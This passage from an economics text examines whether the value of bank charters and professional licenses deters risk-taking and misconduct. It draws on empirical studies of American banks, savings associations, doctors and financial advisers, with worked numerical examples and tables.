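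The strength of the relationship between charter value and risk-taking seems to depend on the period. Galloway, Lee and Roden connected low charter values with greater risk-taking after 1983, and Gan describes their results, along with those of Saunders and Wilson, as sensitive to the years studied. This does not necessarily contradict Keeley, because a bank with a low charter value has a reason to gamble but also needs an opportunity, and deregulation may have provided both. However, an average over several decades could misrepresent the relationship in any one of them.

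### Savings and loan associations in Texas

The worst failures of the 1980s were among savings and loan associations such as Beverly Hills Savings. Their charters lost value for many of the same reasons bank charters did. Investors had also begun to trade mortgage-backed securities, which made home loans less profitable. Then interest rates rose sharply. An association that had made thirty-year loans at 7 percent and now had to pay 10 percent on deposits would lose $3 a year on every $100 lent.

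The Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, blames this first wave of losses on regulation that left associations dependent on long-term, fixed-rate mortgages in one region. In 1980 and 1982 Congress gave associations more freedom to invest, but it kept deposit insurance, and the authorities let hundreds of insolvent associations stay open. Many owners had little capital left and, because their charters were worth little, little reason to rebuild it. Demsetz and colleagues describe how these owners used insured deposits to buy commercial real estate and junk bonds, the high-interest debt of risky companies. Many of these associations failed, and taxpayers had to bail out the deposit insurance fund.

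This history is consistent with the charter value argument, but too much changed at once to tell how much charter value mattered. An insolvent association with new investment powers might have gambled on resurrection even if its charter had still been valuable.

Gan looked for a clearer test in Texas, where the economy depended heavily on oil. In 1986 oil prices collapsed, and a new federal tax law made owning real estate less attractive. By the end of 1987, house prices in Houston were more than 30 percent below their 1984 level, and new housing permits in Texas had fallen to a quarter of their earlier level. The crash wiped out the profits that savings associations were earning on their existing loans. Oil prices and tax law caused the crash, so the associations had not brought it on themselves by gambling. Texas law also gave them unusually wide freedom to choose their investments, so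 those that wanted to take more risk could.

Associations that had lost their current profits still differed in what they could expect to earn later. As in Suarez's model, those with good prospects should avoid risk and the others should gamble. Gan therefore expected the gap in risk between associations with high and low charter values to widen after the crash.

She first estimated charter value from the concentration of each local market, meaning how much of the business a few associations held. Associations in more concentrated markets had higher charter values. She then used these estimates to explain how much risk each association took. After the crash, some associations increased their risk while others reduced it, and those with lower charter values were more likely to increase it. The relationship between charter value and risk also strengthened, as the theory predicted.

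Gan's study thus tests both steps of Keeley's argument in the same group of institutions. Measuring the change after the crash also removes any distortion from bad loans or differences in management, provided the distortion is the same before and after. But a severe crash may change the distortion. The government guarantee probably became more valuable to the weakest associations, raising their q just as they were taking more risk. This alone would have made the predicted pattern harder to find, so it is unlikely to explain Gan's result.

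A more serious difficulty is that the number of competitors was not random. Gan found that market concentration depended almost entirely on population density. Associations in Houston faced more competitors than those in small towns, but they also had different borrowers and more opportunities to finance office buildings. She accounted for population density when estimating charter value, which helps but cannot remove every other difference between large cities and small towns.

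### A capital rule for towns with more than 6,000 people

An experiment on charter value would make it harder for new banks to enter randomly chosen towns, then compare the existing banks there with banks elsewhere. American law created similar conditions in the late nineteenth century. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, used the minimum capital required to found a national bank, which operated under a federal charter. The minimum was $50,000 in a town with no more than 6,000 people, $100,000 in a larger town, and $200,000 in a city with more than 50,000 people.

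The capital requirement was a fixed sum paid at the start. Unlike modern requirements, it did not limit how much a bank could borrow for each dollar of capital, so its main effect was to make new banks more expensive to start. Existing banks did not have to raise more capital when their town's population grew past 6,000, so if they began to behave differently, the likely reason was that potential competitors now faced a higher cost of entry.

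Only the official census, taken every ten years, determined which requirement applied. Charlotte, North Carolina, had 4,473 people in 1870 and 7,094 in 1880. Its population must have passed 6,000 in the 1870s, but the cost of starting a national bank there doubled only when the 1880 figures came out. Carlson and colleagues studied the decade after each census from 1870 to 1890. Among towns that had previously been below the limit, they compared those that narrowly passed it with those that narrowly missed it. A town of 5,900 is likely to resemble a town of 6,100 in most respects other than the cost of starting a bank.

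The period has other advantages for such a comparison. A national bank could have only one office, so most markets were local, and nearly all the towns had just one or two national banks. There was no central bank or federal deposit insurance, and banks had no reason to expect a government rescue. The later removal of branching restrictions is harder to interpret because it also set off a wave of mergers and let banks spread their loans over a wider area. Either change could make a bank safer or riskier even if competition had no effect.

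Carlson and colleagues estimated that towns just above the limit gained 0.21 to 0.28 fewer new national banks over the next ten years than towns just below it, a large effect given that the average town in the sample gained only 0.21. State banks, which often faced lower requirements, did not noticeably fill the gap. Existing national banks in the towns above the limit increased their loans by about 12 to 16 percentage points less over the decade, compared with average growth of 27 percent. They also seem to have held more capital relative to their loans and to have been less likely to hold much property taken from defaulting borrowers, though the evidence for both differences is weaker.

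The most important result is that banks in towns just above the limit were 7 to 9 percentage points less likely to fail in the decade after a census than banks in towns just below it. Only about 4 percent of all banks in the sample failed in that period, so a difference this large is possible only if banks just below the limit failed much more often than average. The estimate also depends on few failures. The main version uses about 1,100 observations of banks in towns near the limit, and at the average rate only about 45 of them would have ended in failure. In a 2019 draft, Carlson and colleagues put the difference at about 5 percentage points. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

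Carlson and colleagues checked the comparison and found no sign that towns had manipulated their population counts to get over the limit. Towns on either side of it had similar numbers of banks, railroad access and manufacturing, although the smaller ones were in counties with more farms. When they repeated the test on new bank openings with false limits between 4,000 and 8,000 people, the effect was strongest at the true limit and disappeared as they moved away from it. If growing towns attracted fewer new banks over time regardless of the limit, a drop should have appeared at other sizes too.

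Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023) reran the original analysis in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, a discussion paper from the Institute for Replication. They reproduced the results except for a small discrepancy caused by a coding error in the analysis of economic growth. Some findings became weaker when they added control variables or removed the top and bottom 1 percent of values.

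| Outcome over ten years | Original estimate for towns just above the limit | Sample average | Result after a change in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.21 to 0.28 fewer | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.21 fewer with controls for local economic growth; mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero |
| Loan growth | 12 to 16 points lower | 27% | 7 to 10 points lower without extreme values; nearly all too uncertain to distinguish from zero |
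| Deposit growth | 11 to 13 points lower | 51% | Almost unchanged without extreme values; close to zero when controlling for earlier deposit growth |
| Capital as a share of loans | 10 to 12 points higher | 59% | 7 to 8 points higher without extreme values |
| Chance of failure | 7 to 9 points lower | 4% | Reproduced, but not tested in these ways |

These checks do not overturn the study. Comparing towns close to the limit should not require many control variables, and adding them sometimes left far fewer observations. When Calef and colleagues controlled for earlier loan growth, for example, the sample shrank from 3,077 observations to 1,145. Most estimates of the effect on lending became larger but less certain. They concluded that the findings were mostly robust but somewhat sensitive to the choice of towns and controls.

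The weaker result for new banks still matters, because the argument depends on the capital rule having discouraged competitors. When Calef and colleagues plotted only towns of 5,000 to 7,000 people and fitted curves to the data, the drop in new banks at the limit became a rise. Curves fitted to a narrow range of data can be erratic, so this is not strong evidence against the original finding, but it shows that the effect does not appear clearly in every analysis of the data.

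Existing banks may have responded to the threat of competition even when no competitor arrived. Carlson and colleagues found a similar difference in loan growth in towns where no new bank opened during the decade. They also found that lending growth slowed soon after the 1880 census figures came out, before new banks had much time to open. This suggests that banks below the limit were lending more to take business that might otherwise have attracted a newcomer. Banks above the limit no longer needed to do this once the cost of entry had doubled.

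The failures may have another explanation. A bank that expands quickly to keep competitors out may accept worse borrowers and rely more on deposits, and so become riskier while trying to protect a valuable charter. Carlson and colleagues did not measure charter value directly, so they could not say how much of the difference in failures came from this kind of expansion and how much came from banks having less to lose. Banks above the limit were also less likely to close voluntarily in hard times, which suggests that their owners expected better profits in the future. Any new national bank above the limit had to be relatively large, so existing banks may have been reacting to the size of a possible competitor as well as to the smaller chance of facing one.

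The study nevertheless provides the strongest evidence here that protection from competition can make banks safer. It compares similar towns under a rule that existing banks did not choose, and it measures bank failures rather than share prices. It also supports the claim by Hellmann and colleagues that competition can encourage risk even without deposit insurance. But the owners of these banks already had much more to lose than modern shareholders do. Their capital equaled about a third of the bank's assets, and if the bank failed they could owe an additional amount up to the book value of their shares. The effect might therefore be quite different in size for a modern bank with 6 percent capital and insured deposits.

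The safer banks gave their customers less credit. In their 2019 draft, Carlson and colleagues estimated that ten years after a town passed the limit, farm output in its county was about $15 to $18 per person lower than it would otherwise have been, compared with an average of about $60. The estimate is rough, because the figures cover whole counties and the results for farming could generally no longer be distinguished from zero when Calef and colleagues removed extreme values. If it is even partly right, some farmers were worse off because the rule had made their local bank's charter more valuable.

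## Why competition does not always make banks riskier

In the basic charter value models, banks compete only for deposits and choose how risky their assets are. But banks hold much of their money in loans, and borrowers can take more risk than the bank would like once they have the money. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argued that this can reverse the usual prediction that competition makes banks riskier. Banks with market power charge higher loan rates, borrowers respond by taking more risk, and more of them default.

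### When expensive loans make borrowers take risks

Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose between two projects. The safer one returns $130 with probability 0.98, the riskier one returns $131 with probability 0.94, and either returns nothing if it fails. If the business must repay $104, the safer project earns it $25.48 on average and the riskier one $25.38, so it chooses the safer project. If it must repay $112, the averages are $17.64 and $17.86, so it chooses the riskier one. The charter value argument applies here to the borrower, because a business that pays more of its profit to the bank has less to lose by failing. The chance of default triples, but the bank still prefers the higher rate because it collects $105.28 on average instead of $101.92.

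In Boyd and de Nicoló's model, a bank's loans all succeed or fail together, so the bank is as likely to fail as its borrowers are. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, let some borrowers default while others repay. Higher loan rates then also increase what the bank earns from the borrowers who repay, which it can use to cover its losses on the others. In their model, a bank's risk of failure can follow a U-shaped curve, falling at first as the number of banks grows and then rising.

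The business loans in the example can produce the same curve. Suppose a bank makes 100 of them, must repay its depositors $100 for each, and has no other assets. The rows of the table run from weak competition to strong.

| Repayment on each loan | Project borrowers choose | Chance that one loan defaults | Defaults the bank can absorb | Chance the bank fails if all loans default together | Chance the bank fails if defaults are independent |
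|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $112 | Riskier | 6% | 10 | 6% | 3.8% |
| $106 | Safer | 2% | 5 | 2% | 1.5% |
| $104 | Safer | 2% | 3 | 2% | 14.1% |

When competition cuts the repayment from $112 to $106, borrowers switch to the safer project and the bank becomes safer too. A further cut to $104 doesn't change their choice, but the bank can survive three defaults instead of five. Real loans fall between the last two columns, because a recession hurts many borrowers at once but rarely all of them.

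Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, tested the loan-rate argument on about 2,500 small American banks in June 2003. Each bank operated in a single rural county, which made its market easy to define. They measured concentration by squaring each competitor's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. Four equal banks would score 2,500, and the average in the sample was 2,856. They measured safety with the Z-score,

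Z = (capital/assets + profit/assets) ÷ (standard deviation of profit/assets),

which shows how many standard deviations profit would have to fall to use up the bank's capital. A bank with capital of 10 percent of assets, a return of 1 percent and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points has a Z-score of about 37, close to the sample's average of 36.

Banks in more concentrated counties had lower Z-scores, although the difference was statistically significant only after Boyd and colleagues accounted for local economic conditions and each bank's size and costs. These banks earned higher profits and held about as much capital as other banks, but their profits varied more. Boyd and colleagues report similar results for about 2,700 banks in 134 countries between 1993 and 2004, though they had to treat each country as a single market.

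The American result is weaker than it looks. A Z-score of 36 means the typical bank was far from failure, and the scores were calculated from only three years of profits. Counties with one bank may also differ from counties with five in other ways that affect profits, such as dependence on a single crop. Boyd and colleagues tried to remove such differences by predicting concentration from a county's income inequality, labor force and farm population. But farm population is a doubtful choice, because poor harvests can make bank profits volatile however many banks there are.

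Banks in concentrated counties also lent out a smaller share of their assets, as Boyd and colleagues had expected from a version of the model in which banks can buy safe bonds. A bank with great market power may prefer not to lend at all, because the loan rate it wants to charge would drive borrowers into very risky projects. In one of their numerical examples, banks make no loans until there are about 23 of them. Risk then jumps, and falls again as more banks enter. The least competitive market in that example is therefore the safest, but only because its banks make no loans.

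Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, looked for changes in competitive pressure that the banks had not caused. They found that stronger competition substantially increased risk and reduced profits, charter values and lending based on long relationships with borrowers. Carlson and colleagues also found that competition increased risk in their study of a nineteenth-century capital rule, and their result is hard to reconcile with the U-shaped curve. Most of the towns they studied had only one or two national banks. The curve suggests that extra competition should make banks in such towns safer, but banks more exposed to new competitors failed more often. Both studies deserve more weight than a comparison of concentrated and unconcentrated counties, because many other factors affect the number of banks in a county. Higher loan rates may still push some borrowers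 into riskier projects, but other effects of competition seem to have been stronger in these settings.

### Why safer loans can accompany more bank failures

Thin margins may also make a bank more careful. In the model in *Competition and risk taking in banking* (Arping, 2019), competition cuts profits and brings banks closer to failure, and they may respond by taking less risk. Competition still always makes banks in the model more likely to fail, because the loss of profit outweighs the extra caution. The working-paper version adds that a large increase in competition can give banks less reason to build up spare capital.

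A bank's conduct and its chance of failure can therefore move in opposite directions. In the table, the bank that collects $104 on each loan makes the same loans as the bank that collects $106, but is about nine times as likely to fail when defaults are independent. Thinner margins could also explain the failures that Carlson and colleagues counted among banks exposed to new competitors. If that was the only cause, competition was dangerous, but the failures would not be evidence that a valuable charter makes owners behave better.

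Arping and Suarez model different choices, although Arping's prediction seems to conflict with Suarez's finding that a bank with a low value to its owners takes as much risk as it can. A bank has a reason to become more careful when that could keep it open, but not when even safe loans would leave it insolvent.

Competition can also make banks more cautious. Doluca, Inderst and Otag describe a 2002 model by Perotti and Suarez in which each of two banks behaves more prudently than a monopolist would, because it hopes to have the market to itself if the other fails. Part of the charter's value then comes from the chance of outliving a reckless competitor. That part would disappear if the regulator let a new bank replace the failed one at once.

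### When charter value comes from risk

Owners can also value a charter because of the risks it lets them take. Saunders and Wilson (2001) found evidence in *An Analysis of Bank Charter Value and Its Risk-Constraining Incentives* that high-risk activities may be a source of charter value. In expansions, investors expect banks to grow, which raises charter values. Banks with high charter values can then raise new capital easily, so charter value and capital rise together. In recessions the relationship may reverse.

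Keeley and other researchers treated a link between high charter values and high capital as a sign that banks were being cautious. If Saunders and Wilson are right, an economic expansion can produce the same link even when no bank has become more careful.

Suppose investors value a bank's charter at $20 million, of which $15 million comes from expected profits on risky property loans. The owners would lose the $20 million if the bank failed, but giving up the risky loans would cost them $15 million for certain, so the threat of revocation gives them little reason to do it. They resemble the Indian officials who stole less from one type of project to keep a job that let them steal more from another. A regulator who relied on the market-to-book ratio would overestimate how much the charter encouraged prudence.

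A safe and profitable main business can also lead a bank to take more risk. Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu argue that a profitable bank can borrow more than other banks and use the money for side bets. In a simple version of the argument, lenders will lend $5 for every $1 of charter value. Each borrowed dollar put into a side bet earns the owners 4 cents on average, but the bet has a 15 percent chance of destroying the bank.

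A bank with a $36 charter can then borrow $180. The bet gains its owners $7.20 and costs them an expected $5.40 in charter value, so they take it. If the charter were worth $72, the bank could borrow $360, and both the gain and the expected loss would double. The owners would still take the bet, as they would with any larger charter. A higher V does not help satisfy the condition g ≤ pV if g grows in the same proportion.

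The problem arises only if the bank can borrow as much as its lenders allow. If the regulator limited the side bet to $100, the owners of the $36 charter would gain $4, which is less than the expected loss. Limits on a bank's borrowing and growth can therefore determine whether its profits make it more cautious or pay for larger gambles.

### When banks have other reasons to be careful

Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, found evidence that high charter values do not always make banks safer. The effect should have been strong in the late 1990s, when American charter values had risen, but they found the opposite. They followed 626 bank holding companies from 1986 to 2003 and measured charter value as the market value of each company's shares divided by the book value of its capital. They estimated that the level toward which this ratio tended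 roughly tripled for large companies after 1991 and doubled for others.

Risk-taking can itself change the ratio, so Furlong and Kwan first predicted the ratio from each company's efficiency and its mix of income, loans and deposits, then compared the prediction with several measures of risk. Until about 1995, companies with higher predicted charter values had clearly fewer bad loans, and their share prices moved less for reasons unrelated to the wider market. Later, both relationships largely disappeared. Among large companies, charter value also stopped predicting how much capital they held. After 1999, large companies with higher charter values appeared slightly more likely to fail, on a measure based on share returns.

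Furlong and Kwan think a likely reason is that banks had much more capital in the later years. By the time they wrote, regulators classed 97 percent of American banks as well capitalized. If a gamble raises the chance of insolvency by 15 percentage points, it costs the owners of a $36 charter an expected $5.40. If the bank has so much capital that the same gamble raises the chance by only 0.1 points, the expected loss is less than 4 cents. Capital also leaves the owners less to gain from gambling, so charter value may have mattered less because capital was already discouraging them from taking risks. Furlong and Kwan add that supervisors paid more attention to risk, and that investors who lent to banks may have become better at charging risky ones more.

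Some of the new charter value may also have done little to discourage risk. Furlong and Kwan suggest that large banks became more valuable partly because investors expected the government to rescue them. Efficiency was the most consistent source of charter value in their study, so good management may again explain both the banks' value and their safety.

The data end five years before the financial crisis of 2008, in which many banks turned out to have too little capital. The American government supplied more capital to over 700 firms, mainly by buying a special class of shares. The effect on incentives depended on the bank's condition. Shareholders of rescued banks stood to gain more from extra risk than shareholders of banks that received no money when both had low charter values and a lot of debt, but less when both had high charter values and little debt.

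One possible explanation is that a rescue leads the owners of a weak bank to expect that someone else will cover future losses, while for the owners of a strong bank it mainly protects a charter they already wanted to keep. The comparison between rescued banks and others is imperfect because banks applied for the money and the government chose among them. Even after matching, the two groups differed in size and capital.

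The effect of competition also varies by country. *Bank competition and stability* (Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens, 2011) found that competition affects risk-taking more where the law restricts banks to fewer activities. Such restrictions can also lower charter values. González's *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives* studied 251 banks in 36 countries from 1995 to 1999 and found that banks under stricter rules had lower charter values and took more risk.

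The index of strictness that González used combines two kinds of rules. Obstacles to opening a bank should make existing charters more valuable, while limits on selling insurance or investing in securities can make them less valuable. The result suggests that the limits on activities had the greater effect, though countries with strict banking laws differ from others in many ways. A regulator therefore cannot assume that every restriction gives license holders more to lose.

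### When a run destroys the charter

Much of a bank's charter value can come from its *deposit franchise*, the profit it expects to make by paying depositors less than the market rate of interest. This profit depends on depositors staying. Suppose a bank has $92 of deposits and $8 of capital and puts all $100 into long-term bonds. Interest rates then rise, and the bonds fall in value to $88, which is $4 less than the bank owes its depositors. But higher market rates also make cheap deposits more valuable to the bank, and if this raises the deposit franchise to $10, the owners' stake is worth $6. If the depositors leave, the bank loses the $10 and has to sell the bonds, and the owners get nothing.

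Depositors with more than the insured amount therefore have a reason to withdraw their money as soon as they expect others to. The owners have $6 to protect, but making only safe investments from now on may not protect it. They needed a reason to be careful earlier, when they bought the bonds and their stake still looked secure.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds. *The not-so-hidden risks of 'hidden-to-maturity' accounting* (Feinstein, Hałaj and Søjmark, 2026) explains how accounting rules delayed recognition of the losses. American banks can classify a bond as held to maturity if they intend and are able to keep it until it is repaid. A fall in the bond's market price then does not reduce the capital they report. But if a bank sells some of these bonds early, it must revalue all of them.

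Suppose a bank with $100 of assets and $8 of capital has $50 of bonds in this category, which are now worth $44. It can report $8 of capital until withdrawals force it to sell one of the bonds. It must then report only $2, and the ratio of its assets to its capital rises from 12.5 to 47. In the model Feinstein and colleagues use, uninsured depositors withdraw money when this ratio exceeds what they will tolerate, so the sale can set off more withdrawals and more sales. They also cite Granja's finding that banks that relied more on this category tended to have less capital and many uninsured deposits. These banks were the least certain to be able to keep their bonds.

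Runs would weaken the charter value argument most if they often struck healthy banks. A charter encourages good conduct only if good conduct makes the owners more likely to keep it. In the earlier example of a bank with no capital, the charter was worth $36, and gambling gained the owners $4.50 but carried an expected loss of charter value of $5.40. Suppose a run also had a 5 percent chance of closing the bank at the end of each year, however it had invested. The charter would then be worth only about $23.60, and the expected loss from gambling would fall to about $3.54. The owners would choose to gamble, even though safe loans still earned them the same profit each year.

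In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found that runs of this kind have been uncommon. Their data cover about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, except for 1942 to 1958. More than 5,000 of these banks failed. Typically, a bank's bad loans increased and its solvency deteriorated for several years before it failed, while it relied more on expensive funding. A bank in the worst 5 percent for both insolvency risk and dependence on such funding had a more than 25 percent chance of failing within three years, at least ten times the average.

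Before federal deposit insurance, deposits at failing banks fell by an average of 13 percent immediately before failure, compared with 2 percent after the insurance was introduced. But Correia and colleagues could predict failures with runs as well as failures without them, which would be impossible if runs happened at random. The assets of banks that failed before deposit insurance eventually brought in an average of only 52 percent of their book value, so most of these banks were probably already insolvent.

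Runs could have destroyed more solvent banks if closing a bank wipes out more of its value, including the value of its deposit franchise. If closure destroys no value, runs on weak but solvent banks can account for less than 8 percent of failures before deposit insurance. If it destroys 20 percent of a bank's value, that share rises to 22 percent. Correia and colleagues consider both assumptions extreme. Bank examiners at the time blamed runs or a shortage of cash for fewer than 2 percent of the failures they classified, although they may have blamed bad loans for some failures in which a run also mattered.

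This evidence supports part of the charter value argument, because a bank that avoided large losses usually kept its charter. It is less clear that owners acted on that incentive in time. Losses often followed rapid loan growth, so many failing banks had apparently taken their largest risks while they still looked successful. Depositors and supervisors were also slow to react to signs of trouble. Such delay gives the owners of a weak bank more time to gamble, and owners who expect it have less reason to fear closure.

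### The claim that survives

Competition affects banks' risk-taking in different ways, so more competitors do not always make banks reckless. There is better evidence that owners take less risk when they expect good profits from prudent business and believe they could lose those profits by being reckless. This evidence is strongest for American banks and savings associations in the 1980s and early 1990s, when many had little capital and could realistically have been closed. Even for these institutions, it is difficult to separate the effect of the charter from that of good management.

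A regulator therefore needs to know where a bank's charter value comes from as well as how large it is. A charter that is valuable because the bank judges borrowers well gives its owners a reason to keep doing so. A charter with the same market price may give them almost no reason to be careful if the price reflects risky loans or an expected rescue. Protecting banks from competitors can strengthen the incentive to be prudent, as it seems to have done in small American towns in the nineteenth century, but it also makes credit scarcer or more expensive. Protection may not make banks safer if they can borrow freely against their profits.

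## Whether professionals behave better because they can lose their licenses

A bank can lose its charter simply by becoming insolvent, but doctors and lawyers face no such automatic test. A licensing board has to decide to act and prove misconduct, so the threat of revocation may be weak even when the license is very valuable.

In 1987 and 1992, Svorny argued that licensing discourages misconduct by doctors because they would lose so much income if they lost their licenses. Her argument can justify practices that economists usually condemn. Bans on advertising may be desirable because they protect the profits that dishonest doctors would lose. Even price fixing could help patients if it lets doctors charge rich patients more than poor ones, because this can raise doctors' incomes without reducing the number of people they treat.

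Many economists think licensing mainly enriches people who already have licenses. Reuben Kessel argued in 1958 that the American Medical Association kept doctors scarce by deciding which medical schools could qualify their graduates for a license. A school that admitted too many students risked losing its approval. Professions that tighten their entry requirements commonly exempt existing members, who can then charge higher prices without paying for the extra training. This gives existing members a reason to lobby for stricter requirements.

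Both views could be right, since the income that enriches doctors is also what they stand to lose. The evidence about motives is mixed. Two studies from the early 1980s found that medical school enrollment responded to demand much as it would in an ordinary market, which is hard to reconcile with Kessel's account. But Svorny's own test supported the critics. She reasoned that if licensing made patients trust doctors more, people would use more medical care where entry rules were strict, despite the higher price. She found that they used less, and concluded that the rules mainly served doctors' interests. Her test treats all patients alike, however, so it could miss gains to some of them.

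### What a license adds to earnings

Kleiner and Krueger (2008), in *The Prevalence and Effects of Occupational Licensing*, estimated that American workers who need a license earn about 15 percent more than similar workers who don't, roughly the same advantage as belonging to a union. Their later survey study, *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, puts the difference at about 18 percent in one version and about 14 percent in the working-paper version. *Occupational Licensing and Immigrants* (2020) reports that earlier studies typically found a difference of 10 to 15 percent.

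In both versions of the later study, government certification had a much smaller effect on pay than licensing did. This fits Svorny's claim that certification gives professionals little to lose.

It is less clear why licensed workers earn more. Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner (2015), in *Analyzing the Labor Market Outcomes of Occupational Licensing*, used a larger survey and found that license holders still earned more after accounting for occupation and other measurable differences. In a later summary, Gittleman and colleagues left open whether the cause was restricted supply or the workers' reputations. A worker who earns more because of unusual ability would keep some of the advantage in another job, so the full earnings premium would overstate the value of the license.

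These estimates give a rough idea of what a license is worth over a career. Suppose an accountant could earn $80,000 a year in a job that needs no license, and values a dollar next year at 95 cents today. The table shows V, the value of the license, counting only the years after the current one.

| Premium for holding a license | Extra pay each year | V with 30 years of work left | V with 5 years of work left |
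|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8,000 | $119,000 | $34,000 |
| 15% | $12,000 | $179,000 | $52,000 |
| 18% | $14,400 | $215,000 | $62,000 |

These figures may be too low for a mid-career accountant. The surveys compare accountants with similar people who have spent years building careers in other fields, but an accountant who loses a license has to start again. If the accountant earning $92,000 had 30 years of work left and could find only a $60,000 job, the license would be worth nearly $480,000.

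By the same reasoning, doctors who lost their licenses would lose the return on their training even if medicine were not an unusually profitable career. Early studies found that it was, but Lindsay argued in 1973 that they had not properly accounted for long hours and the risk of putting so much money into one kind of training. When he corrected for these, he found no sign of unusual profit.

### How often authorities take licenses away

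If licensing protects clients, boards should act mainly against members who harm clients, but if it protects the profession, they should be more concerned with members who embarrass it or break its internal rules.

Svorny cites a 1986 report by the American health department, which found that most disciplinary actions against doctors concerned improper prescribing or the doctor's own abuse of alcohol or drugs. Critics complain that boards were ignoring incompetence, but the threat of revocation was never likely to make an unskilled doctor competent. It could well stop a doctor from selling prescriptions, and that misconduct is easier to prove than most because prescriptions leave written records.

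A study of the Antwerp bar in the 1980s fits the critics' view better. The bar most often punished lawyers for personal conduct, such as drunk driving and unpaid debts, or for offenses against the bar itself, such as failing to give it prompt and truthful information. Even a lawyer with a very valuable license might have had little reason to fear losing it for overcharging a client.

Boards may have changed their priorities since then. Svorny reported that by 1997 better records and disciplinary databases had made it possible to identify doctors whose practice departed from professional norms.

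Critics also note that boards rarely discipline anyone. Svorny replied in 1987 that state medical boards disciplined doctors about as often as courts imposed criminal penalties on the wider population. Neither claim is enough to calculate p, the probability that misconduct leads to revocation, because p also depends on how many license holders misbehave. If one doctor in 1,000 loses a license each year and one in 500 commits a serious offense, p is at most 50 percent. If one in 50 commits such an offense, p is at most 5 percent.

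Public records allow a rough estimate for American financial advisers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that supervises brokers under authority from Congress, publishes each broker's disciplinary history. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) used these histories to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015 in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*. They counted an adviser as having committed misconduct if the record showed, for example, a criminal conviction, a final penalty from a regulator, or a customer complaint that ended in a payment.

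By this measure, about 0.6 percent of advisers committed misconduct in a given year, or roughly 3,900 of the about 650,000 working at a time. FINRA suspended or barred about 700 people in 2015, which is 18 percent of 3,900. The calculation is crude because some of the 700 were probably punished for earlier offenses, and some were only suspended temporarily. It also leaves out unreported misconduct.

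If accountants faced the same 18 percent chance of losing their licenses permanently, the threat of losing the $179,000 license in the table would deter misconduct that gained them up to about $32,000. If half of all misconduct went undetected, the limit would be about $16,000. For comparison, financial advisers or their firms paid customers a median settlement of $40,000, although a customer's loss can be much larger than the adviser's gain.

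### What happens to financial advisers after misconduct

About 7 percent of the advisers whom Egan and colleagues studied had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15 percent. Of those with a record, 27 percent had offended at least twice. If misconduct were randomly distributed among advisers, only about 2 percent would have. By contrast, more than half of American doctors face a malpractice claim at some point, so a single claim is much weaker evidence about a doctor than a misconduct record is about an adviser.

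Employers punished misconduct more often than FINRA did. Of advisers with a new record of misconduct, 48 percent left their firms in the following year, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. Some may have left voluntarily, but the gap remained when Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm in the same county and year. Advisers whose misconduct led to larger payments were also more likely to leave.

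Of the advisers who left their firms after misconduct, 44 percent had found work as advisers at another firm within a year, not far below the 52 percent of other departing advisers who did.

| One year later | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Still at the same firm | 52% | 81% |
| At a different firm | 21% | 10% |
| Out of the industry | 27% | 9% |

Nearly three-quarters of advisers who committed misconduct were therefore still in the industry a year later. But those who changed firms joined firms that paid almost $15,000 a year less than the firms that hired other advisers leaving the same employer at the same time. This estimate relies on pay data for only 75 firms, which employed about a fifth of all advisers. If the difference lasted ten years, it would cost the adviser about $114,000 in present value, at the discount rate used for the accountant. That is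 a serious penalty even though the adviser never lost a license.

The firms that hired these advisers tended to be smaller and employ more people with records of misconduct. Firms where misconduct was common were also less likely to dismiss someone for a new offense. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary households than at those with only wealthy or institutional clients, and in counties with more elderly and fewer college-educated residents. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialize in customers who don't know that disciplinary records exist or how to read them. Such firms can survive as long as the authorities let their advisers keep working.

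If advisers think about the income they could lose, those with more at stake should commit less misconduct. Egan and colleagues found that each additional professional qualification was associated with a roughly 5 percent lower chance of misconduct in a given year, and they suggested that better-qualified advisers may have more to lose. Another possible explanation is that careful people take more exams.

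The theory also predicts more misconduct near retirement, when professionals have little future income left to protect. Egan and colleagues found that misconduct rose slightly with experience, but the pattern was no longer clear once they separated out advisers with less than five years in the industry. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because they did not test advisers near retirement separately.

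### Moving to a different license

Egan and colleagues treated an adviser who disappeared from FINRA's records as having left the industry. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, found that such advisers often had not left. In 2017, for example, FINRA permanently barred a longtime adviser after concluding that he had fabricated documents, traded excessively in customers' accounts and recommended unsuitable investments. He denied the charges and appealed. While the bar was in force, he still held a license to sell insurance in North Carolina, and the website of the firm he founded described his long career without mentioning the bar.

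American law makes such moves easy because no single license covers financial advice. FINRA oversees brokers, federal or state securities regulators oversee investment advisers, and each state licenses people who sell insurance. Insurance sellers can offer products that closely resemble investments, such as the indexed annuity, an insurance contract whose return depends partly on the stock market. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission tried to regulate these annuities, but in 2010 the insurance industry persuaded Congress to exempt them. A broker who loses the right to sell shares can therefore still sell indexed annuities with an insurance license.

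Honigsberg and colleagues found that advisers were significantly more likely to switch to another regulator after serious misconduct, and that those with serious misconduct disproportionately ended up in insurance. Advisers who switched with a history of misconduct were also more likely to offend again. Similarly, Grunwald and Rappaport found in 2020 that American police officers who commit misconduct move to other police departments.

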